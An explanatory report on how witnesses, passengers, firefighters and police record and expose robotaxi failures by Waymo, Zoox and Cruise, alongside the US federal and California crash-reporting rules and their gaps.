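# How witnesses and their cameras expose robotaxi failures, and what this means for AI agents

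## Robotaxis, their regulators and what companies must report

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the vehicle. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving. Company staff elsewhere provide remote assistance by responding to the vehicle's requests or sending it guidance, usually without steering it. Robotaxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. The public has learned of many of their failures from sources outside the company, such as a passer-by with a phone, a firefighter writing up a call, or a school district with cameras on its buses.

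A video, photo, log or written report that such a person makes is an outside record. Before it can have any effect, someone must be present, notice that something is wrong, work out whose vehicle it is, record what happened and pass the record on, and then someone must check it. These steps make up the exposure chain. The less companies must report without being asked, the more depends on this chain, and in the United States they must report mostly crashes.

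### The vehicles, their records and the companies

A robotaxi records far more about a trip than a bystander could film. Its cameras, radar and laser sensors cover the road on all sides, and its software logs what the system detected, what it planned and which commands it sent to the brakes and steering. Remote assistance sessions are also recorded, including the vehicle's request and the staff member's reply. Much of this data reaches the company over the mobile network within moments. Companies can therefore generally report crashes involving automated driving systems promptly and in great detail, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a web page of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

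The company holds all of the data. Passengers, injured pedestrians and fire chiefs have no copy and little means of getting one without a lawsuit. NHTSA can demand the data, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest US robotaxi fleet. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put it at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gave an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Mario Herger, who writes a blog on driverless cars, gave a range of 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi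 service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas and noted that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet figures.

Amazon's Zoox builds a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal vehicle standards assume such controls, so Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge fares. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reported that it got one in July 2026. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Before getting it, Zoox offered free rides in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas, and it planned to begin charging in Las Vegas first, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

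Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, no longer operates. It stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after a crash in San Francisco. Cruise gave regulators incomplete reports about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Four public bodies

NHTSA sets federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. It does not license robotaxi services or examine an ADS before it goes on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that a run of mishaps had prompted the federal government to work on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave in traffic, and that this work was still under way in July 2026.

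The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate federal agency that investigates selected accidents, determines their causes and makes recommendations. It cannot fine a company or order a recall.

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless vehicles on the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, so a robotaxi company also needs the CPUC's permission to sell rides. Other states have their own arrangements, many of them less strict. The California DMV describes its rules as the most comprehensive in the country.

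### The Standing General Order

The main federal reporting duty comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), is dated 24 April 2025 and took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies on an attached list, which had 106 names by May 2026. Its rules are stricter for driverless systems than for "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a human must keep watching the road.

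A company must first decide whether there was a crash. The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An event can count as the robotaxi's crash even if the robotaxi touched nothing. For example, if it brakes without reason and the car behind swerves into a parked van, the crash counts as the robotaxi's if someone alleges that its braking contributed.

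The next condition is that the ADS was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. This rule exists mainly for cars with a human at the wheel, where a system might hand back control just before impact and the crash would otherwise go unreported. A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat will nearly always meet this condition.

Severity then sets the deadline. A company has five calendar days to report a crash in which:

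- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment;
- any vehicle involved strikes a "vulnerable road user", meaning a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else outside a car or truck;
- an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved;
- any vehicle involved needs a tow (for driverless systems only).

Companies must report less serious crashes of their driverless vehicles by the fifteenth of the following month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They must still report crashes with less damage if their vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck something. The exempt crashes are mostly those in which another vehicle lightly bumps a stopped robotaxi from behind.

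Earlier versions of the order were stricter, requiring companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and to report every driverless crash, however minor. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. It adds that most companies call or write immediately after a noteworthy crash. That may well be true, but it means that how quickly the agency can respond to the worst crashes depends on whether a company chooses to get in touch.

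A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What counts as notice

The five days start when the company has notice of the crash, which may be later than the crash itself. The order defines notice as information from any internal or external source, in any form, and its examples include vehicle data, customer complaints, lawsuits and media reports. The company need not have verified the information. If it learns that a local news station has broadcast a bystander's video that appears to show a robotaxi knocking down a cyclist, the five days start even if the company doubts that this is what the video shows.

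This is one of the few places where federal rules give an outside record a definite legal effect. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice answering public comments on the order, defended the breadth of the definition. The agency wants reports while evidence is fresh, and checking allegations first would delay them.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American non-profit that tests products, argued in its comments to the agency that a reporting duty triggered by notice of a crash lets a manufacturer stay ignorant by not collecting crash data. It cited an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when NTSB investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not set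 up the collection to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify and report incidents wherever they have the technical means.

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system in privately owned cars. The problem is smaller for robotaxis, because their operators watch their fleets continuously, but it still exists. If a robotaxi contributes to a collision between two other vehicles and drives on, its data may contain nothing that anyone at the company thinks to look at, and the company may then first learn of the collision from a witness.

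The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, argued by contrast that the definition is too wide, because manufacturers must review every crash they hear of to find the few that qualify. To show the volume, it cited the claims and notices that companies submitted under older federal rules, which averaged about 18,000 a year between 2018 and 2022. It also asked NHTSA to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, to match European practice, and to drop Level 2 systems from the order. NHTSA declined to change any of this.

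### What companies may keep confidential

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with some parts withheld. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather the company designed the system for), and the narrative (the free-text account of what happened). The company ticks a box, puts brackets around the sensitive words in the narrative and sends NHTSA a separate request explaining why they should be confidential. NHTSA then withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the request.

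The order expressly gives companies "no assurance" of confidentiality for any other field. The phrase is a response to *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 decision in which the Supreme Court held that business information can be exempt from disclosure when its owner treats it as private and the government has promised to keep it private. NHTSA keeps most of the form public by refusing that promise in advance.

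Because of privacy rules, the public files give the month of a crash but not the day, and leave off the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. These small omissions make it harder to match a dated phone video with a company's report.

Consumer Reports objected most strongly to treating the crash narrative as confidential. It accepted that some technical specifications may be trade secrets but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential".

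The argument for the redactions is that they protect trade secrets. A competitor could compare software versions and operating limits across hundreds of reports to learn what a company has on the road and where it struggles. NHTSA said that federal law on confidential business information binds it, and that it cannot share such material even with state governments. The Alliance did not defend the redactions in its comments, although it represents developers of driverless vehicles as well as carmakers. It complained that the published raw crash counts are misleading because companies do not report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive.

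That complaint is fair, and NHTSA itself warns readers against comparing companies by their totals. But the remedy would be to disclose more, especially mileage, and the complaint doesn't justify redacting the narrative. The trade-secret argument is plausible for the version number and perhaps for the design domain. It is much weaker for an account of which way the vehicle turned and what it hit, since anyone on the pavement could have seen that. In the narrative, a company also commits itself to a version of events, and without it an outsider has little to compare a video with.

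### The order at the end of 2026

The order is set to expire in April 2028, three years after it was issued. NHTSA received fourteen comments in the spring of 2026 and decided to keep the text unchanged. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the questions of scope and confidentiality.

The duties described above apply at the end of 2026, but a company might try to contest them under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting information of this kind, and people need not answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. The last three-year approval dated from March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA announced that it was seeking a "reinstatement" for another three years.

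### Failures without a crash

NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on driverless vehicles under the order. Every one of them will concern a physical impact.

The order does not require a federal crash report when a robotaxi drives down the wrong side of a street for two blocks while oncoming cars pull over. The robotaxi hits nothing, so there is no crash, and the questions about engagement and severity don't arise. Nor does the order require a crash report when a robotaxi stops across the exit of a fire station and delays an engine, or passes a school bus that has its stop arm out while children are crossing. Each of these could cause a death on another day.

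Some commenters asked NHTSA to widen the order. The agency refused to add near-misses, saying this would increase the burden on companies, and said it had focused the order on the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations. It added that it also uses consumer complaints and media reports to decide whether to investigate, and that it uses these and police reports to check that companies are reporting the crashes they should. The agency can investigate a failure that caused no crash, and companies must separately report any safety defect they identify, but it relies largely on people outside the company to learn of individual failures of this kind.

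In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told driverless car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Such a pattern can build up for a long time without producing a single report under the order. Zoox's exemption, granted the same month, requires the company to report inappropriate stops as well as crashes, but that condition applies only to Zoox.

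### California's rules of April 2026

California went further on 28 April 2026, when it adopted new regulations for all autonomous vehicle companies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. Among other things, they let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather in which it drives. The DMV's previous powers were less targeted. A memo to the industry, California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets out the reporting rules, which vary by permit type.

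Companies testing without a driver send the DMV monthly reports on hard braking, miles travelled and immobilisations (when a vehicle gets stuck). Companies in commercial deployment report immobilisations and miles every quarter, and their first quarterly reports were due by 30 September 2026. Both must also report collisions on a schedule that follows the federal order.

The important new requirement is the immobilisation report, in which commercial operators must list their stuck vehicles for the DMV, whether or not anyone filmed them. Under the memo, makers of privately owned vehicles do not have to give the date, time, coordinates and vehicle number of each case, which implies that robotaxi operators do. A city could then check its own record of a blocked street against the company's list. The mileage reports provide the distance driven, which is missing from the federal data and is needed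 to calculate a failure rate.

The reporting requirements have limits. The memo requires hard-braking data only during testing, so companies no longer have to report it once a service becomes commercial, just as the number of vehicles grows. During deployment, companies must also report system failures, but only when a person ready to take over has to do so, and a robotaxi carries no such person. Quarterly summaries also come too late to help when a fire engine cannot get through.

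The table sets out what a commercial robotaxi company in California must now report.

| Event | To NHTSA | To the California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Within five days of notice | Within five days |
| Other crash above the damage threshold, or in which the robotaxi hit something | By the 15th of the next month | Monthly |
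| Robotaxi stuck in the road, no contact | Nothing | Quarterly |
| Wrong-way driving or illegal passing of a school bus, no contact | Nothing | Nothing, unless a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance, which the company must forward within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |

As the last row shows, even the strictest state rules don't cover a vehicle that breaks the law, hits nothing and keeps moving. One of NHTSA's policy principles is to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state laws, and it encourages states to match the federal requirements. The Alliance would support a national data system if it prohibited separate state and local reporting. If Congress or NHTSA accepted that condition and kept the present federal definition of a crash, companies would no longer have to report stuck vehicles.

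### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a political science paper by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), uses police patrols and fire alarms as metaphors for two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer examines a sample of activities on its own initiative, reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings in the hope of finding violations and deterring others. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine activities, raise complaints and seek remedies, and it acts when someone complains.

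McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. Scholars had long accused Congress of neglecting that duty because it held few systematic inspections. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics had looked only for these "patrols". They argued that Congress had sensibly chosen "alarms", which rely on citizens and interest groups to report problems, and they gave several reasons why legislators would.

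A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that harmed nobody, and a legislator earns little credit from voters for inspecting it. With alarms, the legislator hears from people who have a grievance and gets credit for putting it right. A patrol can also examine only a small sample of what an agency does and will miss many violations that voters care about, whereas an affected group is likely to notice when something hurts it. Complainants also bear much of the cost of an alarm system. McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms could serve a law's purpose better too, because legislators often write vague goals, and concrete complaints help to show what those goals mean in practice. They admitted that legislators who rely on alarms attend more to the concerns of particular individuals and groups than they would with patrols.

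US oversight of robotaxis combines patrols, where regulators monitor companies routinely, with alarms, where they respond to problems raised by others. California's permits and regular data reports lean towards the patrol. The Standing General Order uses both, since companies must report on themselves but a news story or a customer's complaint can trigger that duty. Federal oversight relies heavily on alarms for failures that don't involve a crash.

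Some of the reasoning applies well to robotaxis, since NHTSA could not inspect every trip of 4,000 vehicles, let alone 20,000, and a passer-by's phone costs it nothing. The argument about political credit fits a regulatory agency less well than an elected politician. The argument about coverage assumes that the people who suffer from a violation will notice it, know whom to blame and have reason to complain. That was a reasonable assumption for the farmers, firms and unions who lobbied Congress, but on a city street the witness is often a stranger who happened to be looking, has lost nothing, and may have only a few seconds to get out a phone.

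## What passers-by, passengers and other drivers record

A failure that no company has to report usually becomes public only if all six steps of the exposure chain succeed, from a witness being present to someone checking the record. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that an outsider exposes a failure is the product of the chances at each step. As an illustration, if every step succeeded four times out of five, outsiders would expose about a quarter of failures (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If one step almost never succeeds, outsiders will expose almost no failures, however reliable the other steps are.

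### Why robotaxis are easy to catch

Robotaxi failures are easy to see, recognize and trace to a company. The cars work on public streets in large cities, usually with other people in view, and any passenger is also a witness. Many of their mistakes, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, are obvious to anyone who drives. Waymo's cars carry the company's name and conspicuous roof sensors, so people know at once whose they are. In May 2026 a highway patrol car chased a Waymo through roadworks near San Francisco, and a passenger heard the shout "Stop Waymo", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

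Witnesses can record a robotaxi failure in a few seconds with a phone or dashcam, and a robotaxi that can't handle a situation often pauses long enough for them to do so. They can then upload the footage or send it to a local television station. The footage is easier to check than most things people film on a street, because the company has a full log of the trip and other drivers or the police may have seen the same thing.

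A failure may still have no witness if the robotaxi is empty and on a quiet street at night. Mistakes are also harder to notice when they look like ordinary driving. Someone who sees a robotaxi brake late for a cyclist cannot tell whether the software detected the cyclist late or planned to brake late.

### On the wrong side of the road

In August 2024, Emmie Wuest and Aiselyn Anaya-Hall, two recent Arizona State University graduates, were driving near the campus in Tempe when a Waymo came towards them in their lane. Wuest told the student newspaper that the Waymo had been turning left when the light went red and continued into oncoming traffic. Traffic boxed the women in until a gap opened and they got away. The Waymo took about 15 seconds more to leave the oncoming lanes. The women could see its passenger on the phone and thought he was trying to reach the company. Anaya-Hall filmed the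 incident and Wuest posted the video on TikTok, according to The State Press' *Waymo vehicles* (2024).

KAIT's *Women scream as self-driving Waymo car heads into oncoming traffic toward them* (2024) reports that the women found the car's behaviour funny at first. Anaya-Hall started recording only when Wuest told her to, when the Waymo was already in the junction. The video is therefore good evidence that the car drove the wrong way, but the claim about the red light depends on Wuest's memory. Wuest also asked ABC13, a Houston television station, who is responsible for the mistake if the police pull over a car with no driver.

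Three months earlier, The Auto Wire (2024), a car blog, had described a very similar clip from the same road. In it, a Waymo turned left onto Rural Road from a side street, met cars waiting in the median and drove away in the opposing lane. The clip was among several that went viral shortly before NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024, according to TechYes' *Waymo nhtsa investigation crash wrong side road*. The two videos involve the same company, road and manoeuvre, so they are easy to mistake for one event unless somebody establishes the date and junction of each.

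Another driver, Kimoon Kim, filmed a Waymo driving in the wrong lane in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, in June 2026. The car had stopped to the left of the double yellow line in heavy World Cup traffic, then cut in front of Kim to get back into the correct lane. Kim feared a serious crash. ABC7 Los Angeles' short report, *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026), included no comment from Waymo.

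The Inglewood car hit nothing, so Waymo did not have to file a federal crash report. It did not have to report the drive to the state either, because the police notices that would have covered it began only on 1 July. Kim's video may be the only public record. Videos sometimes lead to official action, as when one of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta prompted a federal investigation, but nobody is required to follow them up.

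### Passengers as witnesses

A passenger sees the failure from the start and knows which trip it was. On 4 July 2026, Rose Peterson was in a Waymo in San Francisco when it pulled up to a four-way stop where a man was setting off a firework in the road, and the car drove over the firework. In a video sent to two local stations, smoke seems to rise from under the car and someone asks whether they are on fire. Waymo said that it was reviewing the incident, that nobody was hurt and that the car was undamaged. It also confirmed that another Waymo, with nobody inside, had driven over a small firework that night and caught fire. WFTV reported both cases in *Waymo cars drive over lit fireworks on July 4, company investigates* (2026).

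Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident, was the passenger who heard the police shouting in May while riding home on Highway 101. Slade said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones into the closed section and sped up, before leaving the freeway and entering a residential neighbourhood. A video a Waymo passenger posted on X shows either the same ride or one very like it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wrote that the incident in that video led Waymo to recall vehicles and suspend freeway service for two months.

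That probably gives the video too much credit. ABC7 Los Angeles reported that records show seven such cases on Bay Area roads in a single day that month. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo's federal recall report in June described more than a dozen. The recall covered the software of almost 4,000 cars. A video of one ride can alert the public to a fault, but it took the company's data to show how often it occurred.

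In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. A passer-by, who did not film anything, heard the boy "screaming for help" and called the emergency services. They lifted one side of the car to free him, and he went to hospital with moderate injuries.

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that an officer heard the boy say the Waymo had told him to get out in the middle of the street. It also reports Waymo's conflicting account to the *Washington Post*, that the boy had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to leave before the car had fully stopped.

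Waymo had to report this crash to NHTSA in any case, because the passenger went to hospital. The passer-by got the boy help, and this also led to a police report containing his version of events. Without that report, the public would have had only Waymo's account of why he was half out of the car. Waymo has the vehicle's record of its speed and doors, which could settle much of the dispute.

### Police scenes in Los Angeles and San Francisco

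At about 3:40 a.m. on 28 November 2025, officers in downtown Los Angeles were arresting a suspect at gunpoint after chasing a stolen vehicle. Bystanders filmed a Waymo as it turned left at a junction full of police cars with their lights and sirens on and drove past the suspect's truck. Police1 headlined its report *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff*, assuming that the car was unaware of the scene.

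*Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) includes accounts from both the company and the police. Waymo said that the car, carrying a passenger, came to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an area that was open and in use by other traffic. It said the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. The police agreed that they had not yet closed the junction, and said that the car had not affected their tactics.

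These details weaken the impression that the robotaxi had broken through a cordon, though a careful human driver would probably have kept away from drawn guns. Waymo said it learns from "unusual events like this one". Scripps News' *Viral Waymo crashes put driverless cars in the spotlight* set that reply beside the company's claim of about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The headline refers to "crashes", although the car in Los Angeles hit nobody. Waymo's figure does not address the clip either, because cars that rarely crash seriously can still behave poorly around police.

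On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, slowing all lanes behind their cars so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo tried to pass them, and an officer swerved into the gap to stop it. The car then dropped back into the queue. Someone in the first row of traffic filmed this, and the video had more than 3.3 million views within two weeks, according to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

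On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the order became public on 17 November. Barmann's headline credited the viral incident, but the DMV's main reason was an imminent hazard "due to recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The day before the traffic break, three Waymos had entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, despite the software changes that followed the May recall.

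The DMV cited both events, so the traffic break mattered, but the department might well have acted on Burlingame alone. One of its conditions for lifting the ban is evidence that the cars can detect and respond to emergency vehicles as well as construction zones. The I-280 episode most likely prompted that condition. Waymo stressed that neither event involved an injury or a collision. It suspended freeway trips in its other markets too.

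Police officers were present on I-280, in Los Angeles and at the roadworks in May, so the people filming were not the only witnesses, but their videos made the incidents public. The CHP said it had not been in touch with Waymo about the traffic break before or afterwards, and Potter found no report of a citation, so the public might never have heard of it without the clip.

### What Zoox found by itself

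Zoox runs a much smaller fleet, and viral videos have played little part in its recalls. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating sudden braking after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test cars. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025. Although the riders were the first to encounter the fault, Zoox had to report the crashes whether or not anyone filmed them.

Two more recalls, both in May 2025, also followed crashes. In the first, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas wrongly predicted what another car would do and collided with it. In the second, a scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a Zoox and fell beside it, and the robotaxi began to move again while the rider was still on the ground. Zoox's vehicles recorded both crashes and the company announced the recalls itself, although the other people involved also knew that something had gone wrong.

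In December 2025 Zoox recalled 332 vehicles over a fault that the company itself was the first to notice. On 26 August it saw one of its robotaxis take a right turn too wide, partly enter the opposing lane and stop in front of oncoming traffic. By early December it had identified 62 cases of its vehicles crossing the centre line near junctions. It said none had caused a collision.

To a bystander, some of those 62 cases would have looked much like the Inglewood drive. A bystander might have recorded one, while Zoox could search the records of its whole fleet. The public knows the number only because Zoox had to file a recall report, and no outsider can check it.

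### What a video can establish

A clear video shows where a vehicle was, what its lights were doing and the order of events. In San Francisco in April 2024, for example, several people filmed a Waymo travelling in the oncoming lane beside a crowd on electric scooters and unicycles. Government Technology could trace the car's movements from their videos. The car crossed a double yellow line, braked on and off as it neared a crosswalk, passed four oncoming vehicles in the next lane and moved back to its own side. It stopped after a unicyclist got in front of it, apparently to guide it back.

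Footage can also show roughly how fast a car was going. On US freeways, a painted lane dash and the gap after it usually measure 40 feet together. If a car covers that distance in 15 frames of a video shot at 30 frames a second, it has travelled 40 feet in half a second, or about 55 mph. The method needs the original frame rate and a clear view of the markings beside the car. Judging distance by eye is less reliable, because a phone's zoom can make two vehicles look closer together than they are.

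It is much harder to establish from outside why the car acted as it did. Waymo said its car in San Francisco had recognised a risk that someone had fallen in its lane, pulled out to pass, and then stayed on the wrong side "longer than necessary". heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* reported that the drive lasted 30 seconds and that a video on Reddit cast doubt on Waymo's account. A video can show whether anyone had fallen, but even if nobody had, Waymo's statement might still be true, because the software could have detected a person who wasn't there. That would be a different fault, and only the vehicle's log could reveal it.

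The I-280 clip has the same gap. Barmann asked whether a Waymo fails to recognise police cars unless their lights are flashing. That may be what happened, or the car may have recognised them but failed to infer that the police wanted traffic to stay behind them. The two faults need different repairs but look identical from the next lane. A passenger can see slightly more, because a screen in the car displays a simplified picture of what the software has detected. Filming that screen would at least show whether the police cars were on it.

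Bystanders also cannot see when a robotaxi is using remote assistance. When it pauses in a junction, its software may be calculating the next move, or it may be waiting for a reply from a member of staff. If it then drives the wrong way, the error could lie in the software, in the advice or in how the software applied the advice.

Companies can fill these gaps, and sometimes do so unprompted. After a Waymo struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company reported the crash to NHTSA and published an account. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car's speeds could be roughly checked against a good video, but no footage of the crash could confirm the 14 mph figure, because it comes from Waymo's own model of human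 driving.

### A pile-up nobody filmed

Witnesses often start filming late, so their videos can mislead viewers about who was at fault. In spring 2026 a TikTok video showed a Waymo stopped among wrecked vehicles at a junction, then signalling and driving away. Many viewers concluded that it had caused a four-car pile-up and fled. The Auto Wire's *Waymo Robotaxi Seen Near Violent Four-Car Crash, Drives Away Calmly* (2026) pointed out that the video never shows the crash. A pickup truck's bonnet is crushed, while the Waymo has a few dents at the rear.

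The blog said such light damage seemed unlikely for a car that had started the pile-up. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because the dents suggest that something hit the Waymo from behind. That could have happened while the car was waiting in a queue, through no fault of its own, or after it had braked for no reason. Waymo had released no data on the crash when the post was published.

An earlier crash shows how misleading an aftermath can be. According to Waymo's report to the California DMV on a December 2024 collision in Los Angeles, its car was waiting at a red light when an oncoming SUV ran the light. The SUV struck a passenger car, narrowly missed a pedestrian and then hit the front of the Waymo and a pickup truck. A person who began filming a minute later would have recorded a robotaxi with a damaged front in the middle of a multi-car wreck. The report is the company's own account,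 but witnesses and traffic cameras could confirm or contradict it. Some early headlines about the Cruise crash of October 2023 also misdescribed the robotaxi's role.

### How people check a clip

News outlets mostly check robotaxi clips by asking people who were there. They identify the person who filmed, match the street to a known place, look for a second angle, and ask the police and the company about the footage. In the I-280 case, the CHP confirmed the sequence to a local station. Confirmation from the company is usually the most informative because the company can find the trip in its logs, but it also has an interest in how the story is reported. In the Los Angeles and unicycle cases, Waymo accepted that the drive had happened but argued about what it meant.

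Outlets often publish before they finish checking. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, covered the I-280 clip on 11 November, before the CHP had commented. The article dated the event to 10 November, when a television station shared the video, but it had happened four days earlier. Outlets also disagreed about who filmed the clip. Potter called it passenger video, while Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, credited a driver. Barmann treated the three Waymos near Burlingame as part of the May video, although the DMV dated that incident to 5 November.

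These slips don't change the main facts of the clip, but they matter when it is used as evidence, because an investigator who asks a company for its data needs the right day and the right car. The original file helps, since phones usually store the time and often the location with a video. Social networks commonly remove that information from uploaded clips, so investigators do better to get the original from the person who filmed it.

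AI-generated video could make witness footage harder to verify. Fabrication was not the issue in any of these cases. Even in the argument over the pile-up, The Auto Wire reported doubts about what the clip left out, not about whether it was real. A convincing fake could still be checked against other people's footage, the memories of anyone at the scene and the company's logs. But if a clip comes from an empty street with a single witness, the logs may be the only check available, and the company would then be judging whether a video of its own failure was genuine.

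## What firefighters and police record

Firefighters and police officers are also outside witnesses, and their employers expect them to write down what goes wrong on a call. San Francisco fire crews wrote reports on driverless cars for a year before the public could read any of them. After journalists obtained them in 2023, the reports became some of the best evidence of how robotaxis behaved around emergencies, because neither California nor the federal government was collecting such evidence.

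### The "Unusual Occurrence" form

San Francisco fire officers use a form called "Unusual Occurrence" to tell the chief about events that aren't a normal part of a call. The officer writes a few numbered sentences and sends the form up the chain of command, where each superior can add a remark. San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* is a released file of these reports from April 2022 to August 2023. It omits most of the writers' names but includes the superiors' remarks.

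In the first report, Engine 12 was driving to a fire just after 4 a.m. when it came up behind a stopped garbage truck. It would normally have gone round, but a driverless Cruise car coming the other way had stopped directly beside the truck. The engine got through only when the garbage collector came running and moved the truck. One superior remarked that the cars were "becoming a nuisance".

The file has only three reports from 2022. Most of the rest date from the spring and summer of 2023, after the state had allowed driverless cars to run in the city around the clock. Superiors began asking crews for number plates and photographs, and in June 2023 the department introduced a separate form called "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". It has boxes for the time, place, company, number of cars and their plates. Crews also use it to record whether they contacted the company and how long the company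 took to respond.

Station 2 was among the first to use it. On 5 June a Waymo had stopped across the station's engine bay, and its passenger walked away while the crew had an urgent medical call to answer. The car took more than two minutes to move. Two days later another Waymo blocked the same bay during another medical call, and the crew waited over eight minutes.

### Pine Street, Post Street and Harrison Street

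On 26 April 2023 a battalion chief arrived at an apartment building on Pine Street and found a Cruise car 10 to 15 feet behind the first engine, where a ladder truck needed to park. The chief waved and walked towards the car to make it go round. Instead it moved forward to within about six feet of the engine, close to a hose and without enough room to turn out easily.

The ladder truck's crew then poked the car and pounded on its windows until one rolled down. A Cruise employee on the intercom apologised for the "inconvenience" and said a team was working on moving the car. The chief answered that if someone had needed rescuing by ladder, it could have been a matter of life and death.

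A senior officer added to this report, "I believe there are many more incidents that are not being reported." The officer told battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up, so that the department could give the company and the authorities a more accurate picture. A later remark on the form reads "number 3 today!"

The Post Street report describes a more dangerous scene. Before dawn on 14 July, fire was coming out of a top-floor window of a fully occupied apartment building. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where Truck 5 could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the street. The car then drove off. The officer took no photographs because the crew had to fight the fire.

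The most serious allegation concerns a pedestrian hit by a vehicle at Seventh and Harrison on 14 August. An ambulance worker wrote that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed the ambulance's departure and "contributed to a poor patient outcome". The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital. Cruise publicly denied that its cars had delayed the ambulance.

A second report on the same call, dated three days after the collision, describes the scene in more detail. Harrison Street has four lanes there. A fire engine and a police car stood in the left lanes to shield the patient, and the two Cruise cars filled the right lanes. The ambulance got out after an officer moved the police car. Neither report records how long this took, and a superior noted that the department was trying to find out.

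The reports are good evidence that the cars were in the way, but weak evidence that the delay contributed to the death. The patient already had the lowest possible score on the scale doctors use to measure consciousness, and nobody had timed the delay.

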